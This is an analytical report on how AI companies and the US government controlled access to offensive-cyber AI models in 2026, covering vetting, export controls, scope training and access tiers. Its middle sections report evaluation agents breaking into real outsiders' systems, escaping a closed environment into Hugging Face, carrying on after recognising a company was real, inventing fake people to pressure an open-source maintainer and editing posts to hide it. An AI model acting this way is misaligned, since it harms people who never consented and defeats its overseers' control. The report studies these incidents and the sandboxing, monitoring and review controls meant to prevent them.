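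The case shows that a provider can verify a person's name, job and skills correctly and still approve an attacker. The US attorney, Jason Reding Quiñones, said Goldberg and Martin used "trusted access and technical skill" to extort their victims. Three criminals are too few to show how common such people are in the security industry, and the Justice Department doesn't describe any use of AI in these attacks.

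### A contractor's login

Project Glasswing had a different weakness, because approving an organization means trusting everyone who can use its access. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group of unauthorized users reportedly used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

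*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where to find the model, apparently in addition to using the login. It based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor, and that it had no sign that the activity had reached beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The evidence Bloomberg described is fairly strong for a story with an anonymous source, though Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm every detail.

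If the reports are right, the people using the model had not passed any of Anthropic's checks on partners. The contractor may have had permission to use Mythos Preview and shared that access, or the contractor's login may have given access to more than Anthropic intended. Better screening of partners such as Apple or Microsoft would not have helped in either case.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, so a leak was bound to happen. A simple calculation supports him. If each of n people independently has a small probability p of letting an outsider in, then:

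```
chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 39% for 5,000 people and 86% for 20,000. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate why a list of 200 famous organizations can be less exclusive than it looks.

Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model. That's possible, but the forum group's success isn't evidence that a foreign intelligence service also gained access, because the group had help from somebody with a valid login.

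### The June directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

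Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Even if Anthropic had checked every user's identity, it wouldn't have solved this quickly. Many people would have shown a driving licence, which may not establish citizenship. A foreign passport wouldn't have settled the question either because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the regulations don't count lawful US residents as foreign nationals. A French engineer living lawfully in Ohio might have been free to use Fable 5, so Anthropic would have had to check residence as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether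 they now needed controls to assess users' nationality.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. It had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

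Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

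The second ground only partly supports the rule. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the rule applied worldwide, so it also covered a Canadian hospital's security team, and the firm found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

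It's also unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export. US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule makes obvious sense when an engineer in California gives a foreigner secret source code, but a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its code or weights.

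In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside these controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

The department could reply that a model's answers can transfer its abilities. In distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument because the deemed export rule excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, but the letter covered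 the two models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Unlike the older licence exception for hacking tools, the June directive did not consider whether a system's owner had given permission, so a foreign tester with a signed contract needed the same licence as a foreigner without permission.

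### The security experts' letter

On June 14, a group of security executives and practitioners asked the government to lift the directive. Their open letter had 54 signatories when Poireault (2026) described it in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and SC Media soon counted more than 100. The signatories included Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos.

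They agreed that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could do the same. Any tool that helps people write secure code has to recognize insecure code, so banning that ability would ban a basic part of defence. They also wanted an open and scientific process for judging AI risks in future.

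Some critics of the directive accepted part of the government's case. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, wrote in *On Fable and Export Controls* that nations have a right to regulate their companies. William Wright of Closed Door Security, who didn't sign the letter, thought the government's action suggested the worry about jailbreaks was real, but he also thought cutting off access so abruptly created chaos.

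The available evidence supports the signatories' view of the jailbreak that prompted the directive. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it.

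That evidence doesn't settle how dangerous Fable 5 was overall, because a different jailbreak might have unlocked something that weaker models couldn't do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company also said someone would probably find one eventually.

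### The government's reasons

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce on June 18 to ask for the evidence. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

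Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer at a congressional hearing in July, saying the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first. Other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

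This explains who judged the risk but not why nationality was the right way to limit it. The government may have had secret intelligence about foreign interest in the models. It may also have chosen export controls, which work by restricting foreigners, because they were the fastest power available. Kessler's testimony doesn't show which explanation is correct.

An executive order of June 2 had already asked agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When a congressman asked what would make the next company volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After June, a developer would have good reason to doubt how voluntary the system was.

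### How access came back

Commerce eased the rule for Mythos 5 first, dropping the licence requirement for a list of organizations on June 26. The letter called them "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption also covered the foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic.

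| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to a few Glasswing partners | Released to the public |
| June 12 | Shut off for all customers | Shut off for all customers |
| June 26 | Cleared for listed US organizations | Still shut off |
| June 30 | Controls lifted, but Anthropic still discussing wider access with the government | Controls lifted |
| July 1 | Available again to a set of US organizations | Available again worldwide |

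To achieve this, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier described earlier and promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

Fable 5 therefore returned to the public worldwide while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. This sequence makes some sense, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. But Anthropic had picked these partners because an attack on them could be catastrophic.

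The government also affected OpenAI's plans. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were and called the arrangement a short-term step. Ten weeks earlier, an OpenAI researcher had said that nobody should be picking winners and losers.

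### How much nationality reveals

Nationality carries some information about risk. Foreign governments run some of the most capable hacking groups, and Anthropic attributes the GTG-1002 campaign to one of them. A citizen of a hostile state may also face pressure from its intelligence services that other people wouldn't. Even a weak signal can be worth acting on if the harm from one such user is large enough.

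The earlier formula for credentials shows how weak a nationality rule could be. If 40% of legitimate requesters and 30% of attackers are American, a rule that admits only Americans multiplies the odds that a requester is legitimate by 40/30, or about 1.33, and shuts out 60% of legitimate requesters. If only 5% of attackers were American, the multiplier would rise to 8, but the rule would still shut out 60% of legitimate requesters. The earlier identity-check example, also with invented numbers, had a multiplier of 90 and shut out 10%.

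Attackers could weaken the signal further, because a foreign intelligence service can steal an American's account or pay someone to open one. Foreign defenders who obey the rule would still be excluded.

A nationality check would have worked badly in the earlier examples. It would have let through Goldberg and Martin, who are American, and an American thief using the hired tester's account. It would have rejected the tester herself if she were a Canadian living in Toronto. The owner of auth-01 decides whether she may attack it, and can hire a tester from any country.

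A rule limited to the countries named in section 744.22 would have excluded far fewer defenders than the June 12 directive did. Organizations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among those that joined Glasswing in June, according to news reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The directive restricted citizens of these countries, all friendly to the United States, as tightly as Russian citizens.

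Commerce relied less on nationality after June 26, when it exempted the listed organizations' foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at one of those organizations could then use Mythos 5, but an American tester who worked alone could not.

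## Keeping agents inside authorized systems, July to November 2026

After a customer is approved to use a model, someone still has to keep the customer's agents on the right machines. In July 2026 it emerged that several organizations with excellent credentials had failed to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had all taken part in hacking exercises they were authorized to run. In each case, agents targeted outsiders who had not consented.

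It's easy to run together three questions about an agent's environment: where the model runs, what it can reach from there, and who controls the systems it reaches. Suppose the hired tester from the earlier examples gives an agent the job of testing auth-01. If the agent runs on the tester's own laptop, it may come across another client's passwords. If the laptop is online, the agent can reach a large part of the world's servers, but the owner of auth-01 controls only a few of them. The outsiders at risk are in the gap between reach and permission:

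```
exposed systems = systems the agent can reach − systems in its scope
```

An agent that can't reach any outside systems can't harm outsiders, even if it behaves badly. Open internet access exposes almost every outside system to the agent, so their safety depends on what the agent does.

### A made-up company with a real address

Irregular builds test environments for AI companies. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag.

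Irregular meant to cut one of these environments off from the internet, and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration left the connection open, so a model could reach the internet without escaping the environment. The fictional target's name also happened to match a real domain name. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models found the real website, mistook it for part of the simulation and broke in through a seemingly basic flaw. It then found and used credentials to operate the site.

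Anthropic had used Irregular's environment too. The company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the runs affected three organizations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

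| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a company that shared the fictional target's name, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published booby-trapped software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | Considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it wasn't |
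| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it saw genuine security certificates from authorities it didn't recognize. It also took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. The date wasn't evidence either way, because a model trained on older text will see an unfamiliar date whenever anyone uses it.

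The newest of the three models behaved best, though it had already broken into a company's systems before it stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this difference between the models, because these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Anthropic says it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fits the other two incidents, but it fits the Opus 4.7 incident less well, because that model kept going after it had worked out that the company was real. Anthropic also points out that its prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

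### A scope list that didn't cover the internet

AISI's test gives some reason to doubt that. AISI deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work much as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the most that the models could do. It then ran one challenge 122 times, with seven models, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

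AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside authorized systems in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These aren't clean estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because some runs influenced later ones. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had opened, and agents in later runs found and used them.

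In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

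The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were less dramatic. OpenAI says the model picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, used it on the code-sharing site GitHub, and opened accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, as a possible way into the simulated network. The attempt failed, and there's no sign that anyone else's system contacted the server.

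In both cases GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to break into the range, which it had permission to attack, but it took an unauthorized route. The same problem could arise with auth-01. The server probably runs some open-source software, but the hired tester's contract gives nobody the right to deceive the volunteers who maintain it. The job would still pass a check on the final target, so every system and person that an agent uses along the way needs checking too.

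AISI's prompt identified the range's networks as fair targets and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI. It didn't say what the agents could do on the open internet, and AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the misbehavior.

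AISI's report does not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Its early analysis of this gave mixed results. AISI had also seen only a few events under very specific conditions, so it couldn't say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

AISI seems unlikely to have staged a stunt to show off how powerful the models were, since it doesn't sell models and, in its report, blames much of what happened on its own choices. Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were such a stunt, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

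### Agents that opened a closed door

The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a deliberately closed environment where OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced research prototype. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because it wanted them to attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says the environment gave the models no direct internet access.

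The agents still escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and it arranged for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved.

OpenAI could have correctly answered all three questions about the environment when this test began, but the agents then changed what they could reach. Similarly, a customer's description of an environment may be wrong a month after the customer files it with an AI company, or an hour after an agent starts work.

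### Good standing and mistaken beliefs

No check on the customer would have prevented these incidents. AISI is a government institute, and AI companies hire Irregular to run this kind of test. Both could have passed any identity check, named a legitimate purpose and honestly signed a statement that they would attack only simulated machines. Vetting can reveal something about what a customer intends, but an agent's behavior also depends on its training, instructions and surroundings.

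Good standing can even add to the danger, because developers switch off safeguards for those who have it. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in all three of its incidents. Companies take a similar risk when they relax filters for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), about the company's programme for such defenders, acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse.

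An agent's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection either. By the same reasoning as the earlier rule for when to refuse, an agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should go ahead only if the harm from attacking an outsider would be less than 99 times the benefit of finishing the exercise. Solving one more test puzzle has little benefit, and breaking into a company's database can do a lot of damage, so even an agent that sure should have stopped to ask.

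Such caution can make a model hard to evaluate, because test designers add realistic details on purpose and the model may stop at every convincing target. But a model that attacks anything it believes is simulated is easy to abuse. The thief with the hired tester's password could call auth-01 a training exercise, and the model would have no better evidence for that than for a typed claim of permission.

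### Training a model to stay in scope

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained it to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". The training included a simulation meant to resemble the Hugging Face incident, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that customers worried that something similar could happen while they tested their own companies. OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions about what it should and shouldn't touch.

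OpenAI measured the result with a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. A honeypot is a system set up to attract attackers. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), the model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by supporting services that are deliberately easy to compromise. If it attacks any of those services, the run counts as a scope violation.

| Model | Added safety instructions | Runs that went out of scope |
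|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51%, or about 1 in 18 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed |

The violation rate fell by a factor of almost 80 from one model to the next, a big improvement on a problem that had just caused real break-ins. Even a low rate can still lead to violations when agents run many jobs. If a customer ran 1,000 jobs as tempting as the ones in the test, each with a 0.07% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%.

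If n independent runs produce no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 4,300 runs without a violation to rule out 0.07%, the model's rate without the added instructions, so a zero from fewer runs could be luck.

Even with a larger sample, the test would still differ from a customer's network. OpenAI trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and tested it with a honeypot that draws on the same incident, so the model may have learned to avoid this kind of bait rather than to respect boundaries in general. The test also clearly separates the assignment from the services around it. In the Irregular incidents, the model attacked a real company after misidentifying it as the target. Even a model that respects boundaries can make that mistake, and an ambiguous contract could cause it too.

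Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI had already included a honeypot test in the system card for Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI told readers to weigh the results alongside the evidence on the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

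AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published later that month, gives another reason to take the warning seriously. It describes tests in which other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could affect anyone. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. GPT-6 Cyber has had further training, so it may do better. But a honeypot made of vulnerable services tests only whether a model resists an easy target nearby, not whether it refuses to deceive a stranger.

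### Limits outside the model

Since July, AISI and the AI companies have also put more emphasis on controls that don't depend on the model's judgment. Four of them are easy to confuse because each restricts a connection or an action somewhere between the customer, the model and the target.

| Control | How it works | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, or sandboxing | The agent runs in a sealed machine without the operator's other files, passwords or systems | An agent that damages or steals from its own operator |
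| Outbound network limits | The agent's machine can connect only to listed destinations | An agent that attacks outsiders |
| Approved source networks | The provider accepts requests to the model only from the customer's registered networks | A thief who uses the customer's credentials from elsewhere |
| Review before execution | A separate check examines a risky action before it happens, and can block it | A harmful or out-of-scope action that the agent is otherwise able to take |

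Isolation alone wasn't enough to prevent AISI's incident. The agents ran in virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that separated them from the institute's other systems. None of them tried to break out, and they didn't need to because they had an open internet connection.

Limits on outbound connections would have stopped those agents from reaching GitHub. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It will also require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. Agents still need tools, but operators can often put them in the sandbox beforehand.

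The list of permitted destinations has to be written carefully. If Irregular had permitted connections to the fictional company's domain name, the agent might still have reached the real website that used that name. It would have been safer to list the simulated machine's own network address and block the route to the internet. Anthropic says that checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began could have helped to catch the problem.

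Accepting requests only from approved networks helps against a thief who copies the hired tester's access key. OpenAI applies this restriction by default to requests that reach GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface, Riley reports. The thief's requests would fail from home but succeed from inside the tester's office network. The restriction does not limit where an agent's attacks go, so it would have made no difference in any of the July incidents, which all began with legitimate users on their own networks.

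Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a setting called auto-review that checks actions before they run if they need more than the agent's ordinary permissions. It can block those that pose a significant risk of destructive behaviour. In August, OpenAI began strongly encouraging approved defenders to use auto-review instead of full access. Organizations can adapt the review policy to their own work, and OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized and to enforce those limits with permission profiles.

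A reviewer's decisions depend on the information it receives. If the operator of Irregular's test had told a reviewer what it told the model, that the target was simulated and there was no internet access, the reviewer might well have approved the attack. The reviewer would have needed a separate way to check where the connection led.

A strong enough agent might get past any of these controls, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and agents keep getting stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest simulated network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so testing a sandbox against Sol doesn't establish that it will contain Astra.

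Real-time monitoring can limit the damage when a barrier fails. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute contained the incident within about an hour of that first alert, but the misconduct had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not find its April incident until July. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. According to Johnson, OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber comes with extra monitoring for rule-breaking and more frequent check-ins with the company when a user asks for high-risk work.

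OpenAI's August guidance also recommends running security work without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. That suits a researcher looking for flaws in a copy of auth-01, but the hired tester's contract covers the live server, so the tester's agent has to connect to it. If the agent gets in, it can act from auth-01, and the limits on the tester's machine don't control what auth-01 can reach. The owner would have to restrict the server's connections during the test, including the one to the payment firm that never agreed to take part.

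## Access tiers by role, work and security controls, August to December 2026

By October 2026, a security team that wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI or Anthropic had to pick a tier and apply for it. OpenAI split its programme for approved defenders into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red on August 10. On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, its list of chosen partners, with its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and divided the result into three tiers. Everyone else gets safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In both schemes, riskier work requires better evidence about the customer and tighter security by the customer.

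### What each tier allows

The table gives the rules as they stood around the start of December, taken from OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An API key is the secret string that a customer's software sends to identify itself to the provider. CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a CVE credit names whoever found one. Single sign-on lets employees reach all their services through one company login.

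| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Evidence | Users | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking patches | Adults on a paid plan; organizations | Identity check for individuals; organizations may have to describe themselves and their work | Chosen by the organization's administrators | Physical security key for individuals |
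| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations | Stronger verification and a separate approval | Chosen by the organization's administrators | Single sign-on and multi-factor login |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work | No default limit | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly; stricter from December 15 |
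| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Penetration tests, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations | Accreditation, CVE credit or other proof of testing work | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network limits, background checks |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Attacks on critical infrastructure with permission, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations | Proof of authority to test such systems, and of work that Red Team Access blocks | 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection |

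Specialized Access is for teams that test things like flight systems, power grids and transfers between banks. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for it, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Some activity is forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent".

All three Anthropic tiers include the same models, including Mythos 5.2, but have different safeguards. OpenAI also varies the models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards, so Blue customers get fewer refusals only on weaker models. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, the model trained to stay within its assigned scope, requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

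Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first in September, according to Riley, who doesn't report how Google chose them.

### A testing firm applies

Suppose the hired tester from the earlier examples works for a small firm that wants Red Team Access. An owner or administrator files one application for the whole firm. The application must come from the Claude account where the firm will use the models, because approval doesn't carry over to the firm's other accounts.

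Anthropic first verifies the business and the applicant. The business gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant goes through the document and selfie check described earlier.

Next, the firm has to show that it tests security professionally. One item in the firm's own name is enough: a recent CVE credit, an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), or a listing as an organization that can issue CVE numbers. A smaller firm with none of these can instead submit all of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, offensive security certificates for two testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

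Finally, the firm attests to its security controls. Anthropic treats these items quite differently:

| Item | How Anthropic establishes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business registration | Checked | Whether the firm's clients are real |
| Applicant's identity | Checked | What the applicant's colleagues are like |
| CVE credit or accreditation | Checked, ideally in a public register | Whether the firm has permission for its next job |
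| Redacted contract or report | Reviewed, with details hidden | Whether the client would confirm it |
| Company devices, network limits, background checks | Attested | Whether the firm does what it says |
| API keys switched off | Attested in part, then enforced by software | Whether someone shares access another way |
| Number of users | Enforced by software | Whether each user is trustworthy |

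Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. That would stop a careless impostor, but I doubt it would stop a patient one that used the route for smaller firms. FIN7's fake security companies had websites and recruited real specialists, some of whom might have held genuine certificates. A front company could register, wait a year and forge a redacted contract. Calling the supposed client would be the best way to catch such a company, but Anthropic accepts a contract or a test report in place of a client reference.

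Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand was slowing reviews. A firm that already qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while it waits. The target for Defense Access decisions is two days, which is quick for a background check but too slow for an emergency like Hugging Face's.

After approval, an administrator still has to turn on access in Claude Console, Anthropic's site for customers who build on its models, by assigning the tier to a workspace (a separate area with its own users). It can't be the default workspace, and the administrator may add only people from the team named in the application. Every administrator of the account takes one of the 75 places. If the firm goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it removes someone.

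The firm still can't use this access for clients, because CVP covers only internal work by default. To add client work, the firm has to register its penetration testing as a "managed service", name a company officer who signs off on it, and wait about another week. The firm's own staff must run the model, and the client may receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* defines a managed service as work on systems that the customer "owns or operates". By that definition, the firm couldn't attack the payment company connected to auth-01 on the basis that auth-01's owner had listed it.

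Anthropic approves the service rather than each engagement, so the firm doesn't need a new application when it takes on auth-01. In-house and government red teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The evidence list for outside firms doesn't include this confirmation, although they are the ones that work on other people's systems.

OpenAI lets Daybreak customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they can't pass access on to outsiders. Firms that want to build the models into services for clients go through a partner programme, whose members include NCC Group, IBM and KPMG. Access to the model stays with the partner, and OpenAI writes that the safeguards for client work "can include" defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the job (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted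 hands*, 2026).

### Linking a cloud account

Many firms use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service and must link their cloud account to their application. On Amazon's service, the applicant enters the account's 12-digit number and creates a "verification role", a named set of permissions, inside the account. On Google's, the applicant runs a command that Anthropic supplies. On Microsoft's, the applicant deploys a Claude model and then runs the commands.

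This check is a proof of control, much like the test for website certificates. The applicant must make a change that requires administrative powers, so entering somebody else's account number is not enough. The change shows Anthropic that the applicant held those powers in that account at the time of the check.

As with certificates, that doesn't prove ownership. The check also covers only the account through which the firm uses Claude. But auth-01 is in the client's account or on the client's own hardware, so the firm could link ten cloud accounts, the maximum for Amazon, without showing that it has any right to attack auth-01.

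### What approval changes technically

Approval can change three parts of the system, and a customer may meet all of them.

The simplest change is to relax the safety classifiers. Anthropic does this for CVP members but leaves its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, unchanged. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to the public Fable 5.1 except for its more permissive safeguards. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI says it similarly removes the system-level guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol that can block legitimate defensive work.

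But the underlying model may still refuse because it was trained to. OpenAI therefore supplies Red customers with a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is based on Sol. OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer high-risk requests and to do better at specialized tasks such as linking several vulnerabilities into one attack.

The third part is a setting that travels with each request. A program that uses OpenAI's models can ask for standard safeguards, Blue or Red. In Codex, users turn on a switch that is off by default. Roughly, the rule is:

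```
reduced refusals =
    the organization has approval for the tier
    AND an administrator has enabled it for this user or project
    AND the chosen model supports the tier
    AND the request asks for it
```

To use a cyber model, a customer has to name it in the request, because asking for Red doesn't switch models. On earlier models, a program that left out the tier setting got the highest tier available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards instead.

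That change is sensible because a company's programmers may send thousands of routine requests for every one that involves an exploit, and an agent doing the routine work doesn't need relaxed safeguards. If the agent goes wrong or somebody tricks it, the ordinary filters still apply. But the setting doesn't stop the thief using the hired tester's account, since the thief can turn it on too.

### What the completion rates measure

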